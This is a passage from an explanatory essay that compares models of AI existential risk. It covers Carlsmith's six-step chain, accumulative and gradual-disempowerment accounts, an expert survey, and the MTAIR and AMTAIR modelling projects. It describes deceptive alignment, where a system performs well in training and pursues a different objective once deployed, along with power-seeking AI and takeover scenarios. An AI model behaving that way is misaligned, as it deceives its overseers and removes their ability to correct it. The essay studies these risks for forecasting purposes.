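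The two sides have since looked for common ground in a joint statement, but they disagree about what divides them. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, treats recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly builds better AI) as a crux, meaning a question whose answer would substantially change someone's estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor say it isn't one for them, because self-improvement wouldn't remove the obstacles outside the system. But they admit in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong about everything if AI achieves it, which makes it at least a partial crux for them too.

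They warn that anyone who mixes their view with that of *AI 2027* may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". Yet they also say that a reader can coherently accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument, as Thompson does. The risk of inconsistency therefore depends on which claims someone combines. For example, a person can consistently expect slow adoption and a high risk of engineered pandemics, but cannot consistently believe both that firms will take decades to adopt AI and that AI will run most of the economy by 2030.

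### Catastrophe without a takeover

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that a superintelligent system causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions from AI gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

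In her account, a decisive catastrophe starts with one system, spreads through almost everything connected to it and accelerates in one direction. An accumulative catastrophe starts in many places and spreads through particular clusters of institutions, and the disruptions make each other worse over time.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and governments and criminals exploit networks of household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust their institutions or each other fail to organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

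No single disruption has to be catastrophic by itself. Suppose a large cyberattack has a 50% chance of happening, and would have a 0.1% chance of causing permanent collapse in a resilient society but a 5% chance in a badly weakened one. If fake videos and unemployment weaken society that much, they raise the total risk from 0.05% to 2.5%, even if they would never cause a permanent collapse by themselves. An analyst who only asked whether each disruption could end civilisation by itself would miss this increase. This is why Kasirzadeh objects to separating the "social" or "ethical" risks of AI from the existential ones.

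One objection to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the pandemic is better evidence that a shock can spread worldwide than that the world couldn't recover from one. The step from severe collapse to permanent collapse is the least supported part of the argument. She doesn't give it a probability, and she leaves open how to set the thresholds at which accumulated damage becomes critical.

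Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control that needn't involve a collapse. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, people lose much of the leverage that kept these institutions responsive to them. Competition puts any firm or country that holds back at a disadvantage.

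The losses also reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence politics, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens who might object. Eventually people may be unable to regain their influence, even if each AI system always does exactly what its owner asks. Dora, who worries about delegation, has a simplified version of this model.

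Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this story's timing and still disagree about its effect. They find gradual change reassuring because it gives people many chances to correct mistakes, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that each round of change leaves people less able to make the next correction. Evidence that AI is spreading slowly wouldn't settle which of them is right.

### The accounts against Carlsmith's steps

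The table below compares the four accounts with Carlsmith's chain. A step is "shared" if the account includes roughly the same claim, "redefined" if it uses a related but different claim, "denied" if it explicitly rejects the claim, and "absent" if its argument doesn't need the step.

| Carlsmith's step | AI as normal technology | Ten steps to AGI | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
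| Timelines | Redefined | Redefined | Absent | Redefined |
| Incentives | Redefined | Absent | Absent | Shared |
| Alignment difficulty | Redefined | Absent | Absent | Redefined |
| High-impact failures | Denied | Absent | Redefined | Absent |
| Disempowerment | Denied | Absent | Absent | Redefined |
| Catastrophe | Absent | Absent | Redefined | Shared |

Only two of the 24 cells are denials, and both belong to Narayanan and Kapoor. The other writers mostly address different subjects. If a survey asked all of them to assign probabilities to Carlsmith's six steps, some of their answers would be low, but rarely because they had examined his reasoning and found it wrong.

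Narayanan and Kapoor's answer on alignment difficulty is the hardest cell to classify. Carlsmith's step is about how hard it is to build safe systems, not whether people could contain unsafe ones. Someone could agree with him that safe systems are much harder to build and still expect ordinary controls to contain the unsafe ones. That person should give a high probability for alignment difficulty and a very low one for high-impact failures. If they instead gave a low probability for alignment difficulty because they weren't worried, their overall probability might be about right, but readers would wrongly conclude that evidence about alignment could change their mind.

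Kasirzadeh's cyberattack wouldn't satisfy Carlsmith's fourth step, even though it would easily do more than the trillion dollars of damage the step requires. The damage has to come from AI systems that seek power in unintended ways. In her story, people may have launched the attack, and much of the harm comes from institutions that were already failing. The last row also differs, because Carlsmith asks whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, while Kasirzadeh has to show that a collapse would be permanent.

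The gradual disempowerment account is closest to Carlsmith's chain in its final outcome. Kulveit and colleagues also think humanity could permanently lose its power, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. In Carlsmith's fifth step, however, power-seeking by AI systems causes the loss. If the systems had only followed their owners' instructions, that step would be false even if nearly everyone had lost control. Kulveit and colleagues are also largely concerned with the "alignment" of economies, states and cultures, which could fail people even if every AI system were aligned with its owner.

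The "shared" mark for incentives is the most generous in the table. Both accounts expect competition to push people towards more capable AI, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require systems with the planning and strategic awareness that Carlsmith has in mind.

### What AI experts say, and which terms they know

These accounts all come from people who have thought about AI risk at length, which many AI experts have not done. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and roughly one in ten responded. About two-thirds of respondents were academics. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Their average scores on the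 nine statements are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered.

Respondents rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale, and Field found two clusters of answers that tended to go together. In the "AI as controllable tool" cluster, people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. In the "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who thought advanced systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

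Many people don't fit neatly into either cluster of answers. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% agreed with both statements if the same people answered both questions. Someone can consistently think a risk is exaggerated and still worth attention.

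The survey also couldn't have found a cluster around accumulative risk or gradual disempowerment, because none of the nine statements was about either. One respondent complained in a free-text answer that people overlook "slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain technical terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. It underlies Carlsmith's concern about power-seeking. Only 21% said they knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (Field's abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" it, which understates how many people recognised the name.)

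People who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in those answers. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. But the correlation could also arise because people who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and some of them become safety researchers.

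In a more direct test of the effect of reading, he gave each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that the texts had made a difference. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect, and reading one excerpt is very different from learning a field.

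We can't judge whether an idea is true by whether experts know its name. Astrologers know far more astrological terms than astronomers do and are much more likely to believe in astrology. People can also consider an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, more than twice the share who knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well.

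An expert's unfamiliarity with the arguments does affect how we should interpret her skepticism. Friedenberg and Halpern distinguish influences an expert rejected from influences she never examined. Thorstad has studied the arguments about power-seeking closely, and his low estimate is a judgement on them. An expert who has never met the idea under any name might give the same number, but it would not be evidence about whether the arguments are sound. Her estimate could still be more accurate than his if her knowledge of building AI systems matters more than familiarity with the arguments.

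## How did the MTAIR project try to fit the arguments into one graph?

The rival accounts often omit Carlsmith's steps but seldom deny them. Someone could therefore try to build one graph containing everyone's variables, so that people who disagree could enter different probabilities in the same model. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which published a preliminary graph in 2021, tried to do roughly this.

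### Earlier maps

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* presents ASI-PATH, a model by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects.) The model is mainly a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to study how systems such as nuclear power plants could fail. The disaster goes at the top, and each layer below shows the events that could cause the event above it. Under an AND gate all of the events have to happen, while under an OR gate one is enough.

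In ASI-PATH, a catastrophe requires six conditions. It must be possible for an AI to reach superintelligence by improving itself, and people must build a "seed" AI that can do it. Containment must fail. People must fail to make the AI's goals safe, the AI must not make them safe by itself, and nothing may deter it from acting on them.

Many skeptics could record their objections here by giving one condition a very low probability, which would make the probability of all six very low. Some writers doubt that self-improvement could ever produce a superintelligence, and others argue that a sufficiently intelligent mind would become altruistic. If each condition had an 80% probability given the earlier ones, the probability of all six would be 26%. Lowering any one of them to 1% would reduce that to 0.3%.

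But the tree has no branch for a catastrophe without a superintelligence, which Kasirzadeh thinks could happen. Barrett and Baum also assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control of its own future isn't inherently catastrophic for humanity, while Carlsmith thinks permanent disempowerment would almost certainly be an existential catastrophe. If AI systems ruled and treated people well, the two models could classify the same events in opposite ways.

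Barrett and Baum entered no probabilities in the tree because they thought many of them were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. In 2017 they and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used the tree to analyse a disagreement about superintelligence between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel and a co-author had argued that connecting an AI to the outside world could sometimes make it safer. The tree has containment on one side and safe goals on the other, so if isolating an AI can make its goals worse, the tree needs a link between the two sides as well as different probabilities.

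In 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew an informal map of the main hypotheses and cruxes in debates about AI alignment, showing how they bear on each other. MTAIR began as an attempt to extend this map and turn it into a quantitative model. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project, Cottier joined the team, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory paid for the first year. The team built its graph in Analytica, a program for decision models in which a node can contain a smaller graph, called a module. They presented the graph in a series of posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*.

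### From analogies to outcomes

The graph centres on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The team defines this as machines that, individually or collectively, can do or quickly learn to do almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans do. Unlike Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition of transformative AGI, this one doesn't require robots or set a maximum price.

The first module collects analogies from human evolution, human culture, the brain, machine learning and the history of AI. People use these to argue about how hard it will be to make AI smarter once it reaches HLMI. For example, if the human neocortex has much the same structure throughout, a simple algorithm may be enough for high intelligence, and further improvements may be easy.

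The team used a naive Bayes classifier to separate how certain a claim about the brain is from how much it should change our expectations about AI. Suppose someone thinks improvements are equally likely to be easy or hard, and that the neocortex is 80% likely to be uniform if they are easy and 50% likely if they are hard. If she becomes sure that the neocortex is uniform, her probability that improvements are easy should rise from 50% to 62%. Becoming sure of a second claim with the same two probabilities, perhaps that the human genome is too small to specify a complicated brain, would raise it to 72%.

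The method is "naive" because it treats the claims as independent of each other within each kind of world. But a uniform neocortex and a small genome may both be signs of one fact, that the brain has a simple design. In that case the method counts some of the same evidence twice, and the graph's probabilities will be too extreme.

Two more modules estimate when HLMI will arrive. One calculates how much computing power a project could afford by dividing its budget by the price of computation. If a government starts a large project, for instance, the budget rises to about 1% of the richest country's GDP, a figure based on the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project. The other module covers several routes to HLMI, each of which needs both hardware and software, and uses the date when the first one succeeds. The result goes into a weighted average with outside-view estimates, such as extrapolations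 of past progress in AI.

The team noticed two biases in this procedure. The earliest of several uncertain dates is likely to be one that someone estimated too early. Each route also has to wait for the last of its requirements, so its date is the latest of several uncertain dates, which is likely to be too late. The team didn't know which of these opposing biases was larger and corrected neither.

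The takeoff modules cover what happens around the arrival of HLMI, including whether AI systems improve themselves, whether their abilities jump suddenly, and whether one project or many have them. *Modeling Risks from Learned Optimization* describes another module, about AI systems that acquire goals during training. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term "mesa-optimization" for cases in which a learned model, such as a neural network, is itself an optimizer. The most worrying version in MTAIR's graph is deceptive alignment, in which a system performs well in training so that people will deploy it and it can then pursue a different objective.

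Safety research can reduce the danger by aligning HLMI before anyone builds it, or by making it corrigible, meaning that people can fix its behaviour as problems appear. Misaligned HLMI occurs only if HLMI is built and both approaches fail. The second approach is harder if progress is very fast, because people have less time to notice a problem. The team called its treatment of the research agendas approximate because it was still working out how several of them were supposed to help.

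The model has two main outputs. In the first, "Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI", a project or coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to neutralise any opposition) and then causes an existential catastrophe. The label is a little misleading, because the model includes cases in which the AI does what its owners want and the owners are responsible for the catastrophe.

The second output, "Loss of Control", covers catastrophes in which nobody gains a decisive advantage, and the team models three of them. In a slow-rolling catastrophe, AI systems pursue poor substitutes for what people want, and humanity gradually loses control. In a correlated automation failure, influence-seeking systems fail, and a society that depends on them can't recover. In "Extreme Moloch", competition is so intense that it destroys most of what people value, even if each system is technically aligned.

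The earlier modules affect these outputs through economic growth, for example. The team assumes that a project responsible for more than half of the world's output has in effect taken over, even if it never attacks or manipulates anyone. If a project started with 1% and its output doubled every year relative to everyone else's, it would take about 6.6 years to pass half, so a rival two years behind would have plenty of time to catch up. If its relative output doubled every two months, it would take only 13 months, and the rival would be too late. The team treats more than half of world output as the most advantage a project could need, and notes that Hitler came to power in Germany without first owning most of its economy.

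### Following one claim through the graph

People have long disagreed about whether advanced AI systems will be agents that pursue their own goals. Some instead expect a large collection of AI services, with agents as one product among many. The definition of HLMI allows for this because the machines can do the work collectively, so someone who doubts that AI will be agentic can still accept the graph's first node.

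The claim affects the takeover output in two ways. If HLMI is an agent, it is more likely to seek influence as a means to its goals, and so more likely to pursue a decisive strategic advantage when it can get one. An agent may also try to improve itself or design a successor, which could speed up the takeoff and make such an advantage easier to get.

Suppose someone thinks HLMI has a 60% chance of being an agent, and that it has a 70% chance of seeking influence if it is one and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her overall probability of influence-seeking is then 50%. She also gives a 30% chance that the leading project could gain a decisive advantage and a 40% chance that its AI is misaligned. If these three are independent, and we ignore takeovers that people direct, the risk is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 6%.

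A colleague then convinces her that there is only a 10% chance HLMI will be an agent. The probability of influence-seeking falls to 25% and the risk to 3%. If she also concludes that takeoff will be slower, and lowers the chance of a decisive advantage from 30% to 20%, the risk falls to 2%. In a chain with "AI systems are agents" as a necessary step, her change of mind about agency alone would have divided the risk by six. The risk falls by less in the graph because the systems might seek influence for other reasons.

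Her new view affects the three kinds of lost control differently. A correlated automation failure becomes less likely because it requires influence-seeking. The slow-rolling catastrophe and Extreme Moloch don't require it, and they might become slightly more likely, since both can happen only if nobody gains a decisive advantage first. The graph improves on a single chain here, because in a chain someone who stops expecting AI agents may appear to have stopped expecting any AI catastrophe.

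However, this was the least complete part of the graph. The team planned a module on whether HLMI would be an agent that maximises a utility function, but it was unfinished and the posts don't cover it. The graph showed what follows if HLMI is such an agent, but it didn't yet include nodes for the arguments for and against that claim.

### What an arrow means

In MTAIR's graph, an arrow from A to B means that information about A should affect one's estimate of B, whether or not A causes B. The team was open about this, and it does no harm in forecasting. For example, wet pavements are good evidence that it has rained, even though they don't cause rain.

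Whether a link in the graph represents a cause or only evidence matters to someone who wants to use the graph to choose a policy. The economist Robin Hanson argues that if machine learning were advancing in sudden leaps, a few breakthrough papers would receive a very disproportionate share of the citations. In the graph, a more even spread of citations is therefore evidence that improvements in intelligence are hard to make. But forcing researchers to spread their citations more evenly wouldn't make AI harder to improve.

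The same mistake is easier to make with a more realistic policy. The model allows for the argument that, if HLMI were close, AI would already be causing more disruption. Suppose someone gives a 30% probability that HLMI is close, and expects to see major disruption with 80% probability if it is and 20% if it isn't. If she sees none, her probability should fall to about 10%. Now suppose that a government prevents the disruption by banning firms from replacing workers with AI. She again sees no disruption, but she learns almost nothing from this, so her probability should stay near 30%. A graph that records only which facts are informative can't distinguish these cases.

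Some of MTAIR's arrows represent causes, such as the one from a project's budget to the computing power it can buy, so a user could safely ask what a larger budget would do. Barrett and Baum's ASI-PATH goes further by giving interventions, such as boards that review risky research, their own nodes to show where they would act on the tree. To support similar questions throughout, MTAIR would need to mark which arrows are causal and defend each one, and experts could disagree about the markings as much as they do about the probabilities. This matters because the team hoped people would eventually use the model to compare alignment strategies.

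### Can a skeptic use the graph?

The accounts in the previous section provide a way to test the graph. A skeptic should be able to express her view by choosing values for the existing nodes. If she can reach her overall estimate only by entering a number she doesn't believe, the graph needs new nodes.

Narayanan and Kapoor could express much of their view in the graph. They could give a high probability that people will correct AI systems as they go, and a low one that any project gains a decisive advantage, since the graph allows for governments, institutions, laws and other AI systems preventing it. But they would need a separate node for adoption. The graph's variable for how much HLMI speeds up the world economy isn't enough, because a low value could mean either that AI isn't very capable or that firms are slow to use capable AI, and the difference is central to their argument. News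 of a much better AI model would be a reason to raise the value if it was low because of limited capability, but not if the cause was slow adoption.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could enter their views on the price of computation directly. Their step about robots would disappear, because HLMI doesn't require robots. The wars, pandemics and depressions they consider would be harder to include. In the model, budgets never fall before HLMI arrives, because the team expects that they would recover by then. This is reasonable for estimating whether HLMI will ever arrive, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders want to know whether it will arrive by 2043, and a ten-year interruption could change that answer.

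The graph fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument best. It has nodes for the incentive to remove people from decisions and for society's dependence on AI, and Extreme Moloch can happen without misaligned systems. Dora could use these nodes to represent her worry about delegation. The remaining problem is that the graph has no cycles. It can include each half of the loop between economic and political power that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it can't feed the effect back to its starting point.

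The graph fits Kasirzadeh's argument worst. Both of its main outputs are about what happens after HLMI arrives, whereas the fabricated media, unemployment and cyberattacks in her story could come from much weaker systems. If she thought HLMI would never arrive, the graph would put the risk at zero, but her argument implies there would still be some. To include her view, the team would have to add variables for social disruption and resilience, with arrows that bypass HLMI. The team also chose to ignore the possibility that humanity recovers from a temporary loss of control, and her argument depends on whether humanity can recover.

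The graph's first module includes whether "general intelligence" is a coherent concept, which makes room for one very basic objection. The AI researcher François Chollet denies that an intelligence explosion is possible, partly because he doubts that intelligence is a single thing that people can scale up. Someone who shares his doubt can say so in this module, but may still find the later questions hard to answer, since nearly all of them are about a kind of machine defined by its general abilities.

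### Asking experts what they mean

The team described the usual way to get numbers for its graph. Modellers draw a graph and ask experts whether its structure is right. The experts then give a probability distribution for each uncertain variable, and the modellers average these distributions at each node. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws values from the averaged distributions many thousands of times to estimate how often each outcome occurs. The team thought this would work in a field where people agree about the structure, but that it wouldn't be enough for AI.

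For example, Ada thinks a race makes it more likely that someone will deploy misaligned systems, while Cleo thinks a race makes such a deployment more dangerous. Suppose a survey uses Ada's graph, which has no arrow from the race to catastrophe. Cleo has to give one probability of catastrophe after a deployment, so she averages over worlds with and without a race and says 20%, the same as Ada. Averaging Ada's 20% and Cleo's 30% for the probability of a deployment without a race gives 25%, so the survey's estimate of the risk after ending the race is 0.25 × 0.2 = 5%. But Ada thinks the risk would be 4% and Cleo thinks 3%, so the survey understates the benefit of ending the race by both their estimates. Asking more experts the same questions wouldn't fix this error.

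The wording of the questions is also a problem. The team's example was whether mesa-optimizers will emerge. Researchers disagree about what counts as a mesa-optimizer, so their answers would be about different claims. People who aren't already worried about the subject would probably struggle to answer, and leaving them out would bias the results towards concern. Field's later survey suggests this fear was reasonable.

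The team therefore wanted to find out how experts think before asking them for probabilities. Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble adapted pile sorting, a method from sociology and anthropology. The interviewer gives an expert cards, each with a term from AI safety, and asks her to group them in whatever way seems useful. She can add cards for missing terms and copy a card that belongs in two groups. As she sorts, the interviewer asks why she put certain cards together and whether other people would agree. The team would then compare the experts' groupings to see where their concepts conflict.

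A card sort could show that one expert groups "deception" with training failures and another groups it with cybercrime, which would be useful to know before asking both how likely deception is. But the sort alone wouldn't show which way either expert would draw the causal arrows between concepts. The team also admitted that it didn't know how to summarise the results except through long qualitative discussions. That is a serious limitation for a project that aimed to produce numbers, because someone would still have to decide which concepts become nodes.

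To estimate the probabilities, the team considered combining experts with generalist forecasters, because experts may be better at identifying which variables matter and generalists may be better at assigning probabilities. It also planned to include "meta-uncertainty", its term for everything a sensible decision-maker would consider that isn't itself a question about AI. This includes how reliable long-term forecasts are, whether the team had asked its questions well, and whether the graph has the right structure. Someone who distrusts all long-term forecasts could then be less confident in the graph's conclusions without pretending to doubt any particular step, which Carlsmith's chain gives her no way to do.

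### What the project finished

In June 2022 the team published a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*. It explains the model from the analogies to the failure modes, and presents an "initial software-based implementation" that can incorporate probability estimates, which is well short of a model that contains experts' estimates. While the posts were coming out, a team member told a reader that people could already enter their own numbers and see updated results, but that the team hadn't yet got to much of the quantitative work or the formal elicitation.

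Outside experts seem never to have taken part in a formal elicitation for the graph before the report. When the team explained its card-sorting plan, it had tried the method only internally. The report's abstract mentions "engagement with experts", but this could mean the feedback that many researchers gave on drafts and posts. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* calls comments from readers "a form of expert engagement / elicitation". Several comments did improve the wording of the graph's nodes or raise possibilities it had missed. But most people who comment on a long technical series about AI risk already find the subject worth their time, so they are a poor sample of those who would reject the graph's structure.

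MTAIR therefore produced a detailed map of the disagreement and a program that could take numerical estimates. It didn't show whether experts from different camps would accept the same structure, or what overall estimate they would get from it. A much smaller 2023 model, which weighted Carlsmith's chain against outside views, did produce an overall estimate.

### Building the graphs with language models

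One obstacle to a project like MTAIR is the labour of formalising arguments by hand. Meyer (2025) estimates, from the MTAIR team's reports and the complexity of its models, that each argument takes 200 to 400 hours of expert time. His master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents AMTAIR, a system intended to reduce this labour by using language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks.

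*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the thesis's second chapter, describes his first attempt. The language model produced a structure that looked reasonable, but half of the nodes were subtly wrong and several causal links pointed backwards. The probabilities had no discernible relationship to the text. When he ran it again, he got a different structure.

He responded by splitting the task into two stages. In the first, the language model identifies the claims in a text and which of them cause which, and writes them as an indented list in a notation called ArgDown. In the second, the system generates a question for each probability the network needs and tries to answer it from the text. Explicit figures are easy to use, but the system has to convert words into numbers, so "very likely" might become 85% and "at least 30%" a range from 30% to 100%. Separating the stages lets a person check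 the structure before numbers make it look authoritative.

Meyer tested the system on a textbook example about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, and on Carlsmith's report. He also compared its output with models that people had extracted by hand. He concludes that it works imperfectly but well enough to show the idea is feasible. The textbook example is an easy test, since language models have probably seen many versions of it. Carlsmith's report is a more realistic test, but he numbers his premises and states their probabilities. Most writers on AI risk, including Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al., give no such list, and automatic extraction would be most useful for their arguments.

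Even Carlsmith's argument is easy to misstate. The chapter's main text and its footnotes each attribute a different list of six premises to him, and neither list is correct.

| | Main text | Footnotes | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transformative AI this century, 80% | APS systems by 2070, 65% | Timelines, 65% |
| 2 | AI systems pursue objectives in the world, 95% | Alignment difficulty, 40% | Incentives, 80% |
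| 3 | Systems have incentives to seek power, 40% | Deployment despite misalignment, 70% | Alignment difficulty, 40% |
| 4 | Systems are capable enough to be an existential threat, 65% | Power-seeking with high impact, 65% | High-impact failures, 65% |
| 5 | Systems are misaligned despite safety efforts, 50% | Disempowerment, 40% | Disempowerment, 40% |
| 6 | Power-seeking leads to catastrophe, 65% | Catastrophe, 95% | Catastrophe, 95% |
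| Product | 6.4% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

The chapter gives the total as 5% in both the main text and the footnotes. The premises in the main text don't multiply to 5%, so checking the multiplication would reveal a mistake. The footnotes are more likely to mislead because their product is close to 5% and five of their six numbers are Carlsmith's own. However, they omit his premise about incentives to build APS systems and replace it with a premise, further down the list, about deploying misaligned ones.

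The difference between 4.5% and 5.1% hardly matters to someone who only wants the total, but it matters a great deal to someone comparing Carlsmith with his critics. Thorstad gave incentives a probability of 20%, but the footnotes have no premise that this estimate applies to. The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith most about disempowerment, which the main text doesn't list as a separate premise. Someone comparing networks made from these lists would miss these two disagreements and might report false ones created by the extraction.

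*Context and Theoretical Foundations* attributes the main list to MTAIR's version of the model and mentions that Carlsmith's report exists in several versions. That might explain some differences from his original figures, but not why the main text and its footnotes disagree. Both lists illustrate mistakes that a reader could easily miss, whether a person or a language model did the extraction. They don't measure how often the software makes mistakes, because both are in the chapter's prose.

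A short sample network in the same chapter has a different fault. It gives human disempowerment a 20% probability and existential catastrophe 5%. But it also gives catastrophe a 95% probability if people are disempowered and 0.1% if they aren't, which implies a total probability of about 19% (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.001), not 5%. Software can detect this kind of contradiction because in a Bayesian network the parents' probabilities and the conditional ones determine the total. It can't detect a missing premise in the same way, since a network without that premise can still be consistent.

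The chapter is also unreliable about MTAIR's history. It says the project gathered probabilities through "structured expert interviews", which conflicts with the team's own account of its progress.

Faster extraction would help with reconciliation only if the networks were comparable. Suppose AMTAIR turned Carlsmith's report and Kasirzadeh's paper into two networks with almost no variables in common. Some of the difference would come from what Carlsmith and Kasirzadeh believe, but some might come from how the language model happened to divide up each text on that run. To find out, one could process each text twenty times and check whether networks from the same text resemble each other more than networks from different texts do. Even if they did, somebody would still have to decide whether "disempowerment" in one network and "collapse" in the other are the same event. Meyer expects a similar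 problem in linking his networks to forecasting platforms, because a variable like "AI causes human extinction" may correspond to several forecasting questions without exactly matching any of them.

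## What happened when Carlsmith's chain was weighted against outside views?

The MTAIR graph could represent many arguments, but experts never supplied estimates for it. The project's next model included estimates, though it could represent far fewer arguments. Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023), in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, put Carlsmith's six steps into Analytica, added two scores for outside-view arguments, and let readers run the model in a web browser with their own numbers.

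The team calls Carlsmith's chain a starting point. They think it is very hard to merge several arguments about AI into one coherent model, because the arguments often rest on incompatible concepts. By some counts, they say, the field has as many as five partly overlapping worldviews, each concerned with a different threat. Counting the arguments on each side doesn't help, since many share assumptions. The team eventually wanted to evaluate several detailed models, including conflicting ones, and treat each as a competing expert. Carlsmith's chain was a convenient first model because reviewers had already given probabilities for its steps.

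### From six answers to one figure

A user begins by entering a probability for each step, and the model multiplies them. She can then add the reviewers' answers and choose a weight for each person, including herself. Next she scores the outside-view arguments between 0 and 1 and weights those too. Finally, she weights the chain against the outside views. The software fixes the outside views' weight at 1, so entering 3 for the chain makes it count three times as much.

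The post describes these weights in words but doesn't state the formulas the software uses. Weighted arithmetic averages fit the description, so the example below uses them. Emil, an imaginary user, gives his own chain a weight of 2 and gives Garfinkel and Kokotajlo a weight of 1 each.

| Stage | Formula | Emil's figures |
|---|---|---|
| His own chain | p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆ | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.3% |
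| Each reviewer's chain | The same product, from the reviewer's answers | Garfinkel 0.4%, Kokotajlo 43.5% |
| Inside view | Sum of (weight × chain) / sum of weights | (2 × 1.3% + 0.4% + 43.5%) / 4 = 11.6% |
| Outside view | Sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights | (1 × 10% + 2 × 1%) / 3 = 4% |
| Final figure | (k × inside + outside) / (k + 1) | With k = 3: (3 × 11.6% + 4%) / 4 = 9.7% |

Emil trusts himself twice as much as he trusts Kokotajlo, but Kokotajlo's chain accounts for about 8 of the 9.7 percentage points. If Emil dropped Kokotajlo's chain, the final figure would be 1.7%. Weighting the inside and outside views equally would have a much smaller effect, lowering the figure from 9.7% to 7.8%. The order of operations also matters. If the software averaged the three people's answers at each step before multiplying, Emil's inside view would be 3.8% instead of 11.6%.

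Martin and colleagues let users choose their own deadline because, they argue, the model's logic stays the same. That is true of a user's own chain, but the reviewers answered for 2070. A user who has 2100 in mind and gives the reviewers any weight is therefore averaging forecasts for different dates.

### The median and the empty entries

Martin and colleagues give the median among the reviewers as 9.15%, but this is probably the product of the median answers at each step rather than a typical reviewer's total. In the published answers, nine of the twelve reviewers gave a number at every step. Multiplying their median answers gives 9.6%, and the 9.15% may come from a slightly different set of reviewers. The median of the nine reviewers' individual products is 3.5%, and six of the nine products are below 9.15%.

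The model's results table also has a few empty entries, which Martin and colleagues attribute to reviewers' reluctance to accept Carlsmith's decomposition. Three of the twelve reviewers stated a total but didn't answer all six steps. Soares's total was above 77%, Wallace's was 2%, and the second anonymous reviewer's was below 0.001%. The software multiplies the six answers, so it can't compute a result when one is missing.

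Leaving these three people out lowers the mean stated total from about 17% for all twelve to about 14% for the nine complete reviewers, but raises the median from about 3% to 3.5%. It removes the highest total and the second lowest, which makes the reviewers look more alike than they were. The omission also removes evidence about structure, because without the people who declined to use the steps, the remaining nine appear to share a model and differ only in their probabilities. Soares had given six off-the-cuff answers elsewhere, and the software could have accepted a stated total from the other two.

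The reviewers were also a selected group before they answered the first question, because they had all agreed to work through a long report on power-seeking AI. Kasirzadeh or Narayanan might have thought the report was about the wrong danger. Carlsmith notes in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that an academic economist also reviewed the report but declined to make the review public in the same format. He added the superforecasters' much lower estimates to that page in October 2023, two months after the model came out.

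A full set of answers also doesn't show that someone accepts the steps. In a comment under the post, one of the model's makers describes a workshop on it with research fellows from PIBBSS, an AI safety organisation. The fellows discussed a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure, and thought a trillion dollars of damage was an unnatural step towards it. They also noticed that some developers can succeed at alignment even when it is hard. A forecaster answering the later steps therefore has to average over worlds where aligned systems help with defence and worlds where no such systems exist. Two people could both write 40% for disempowerment after imagining quite different mixtures of these worlds.

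### A distribution over opinions

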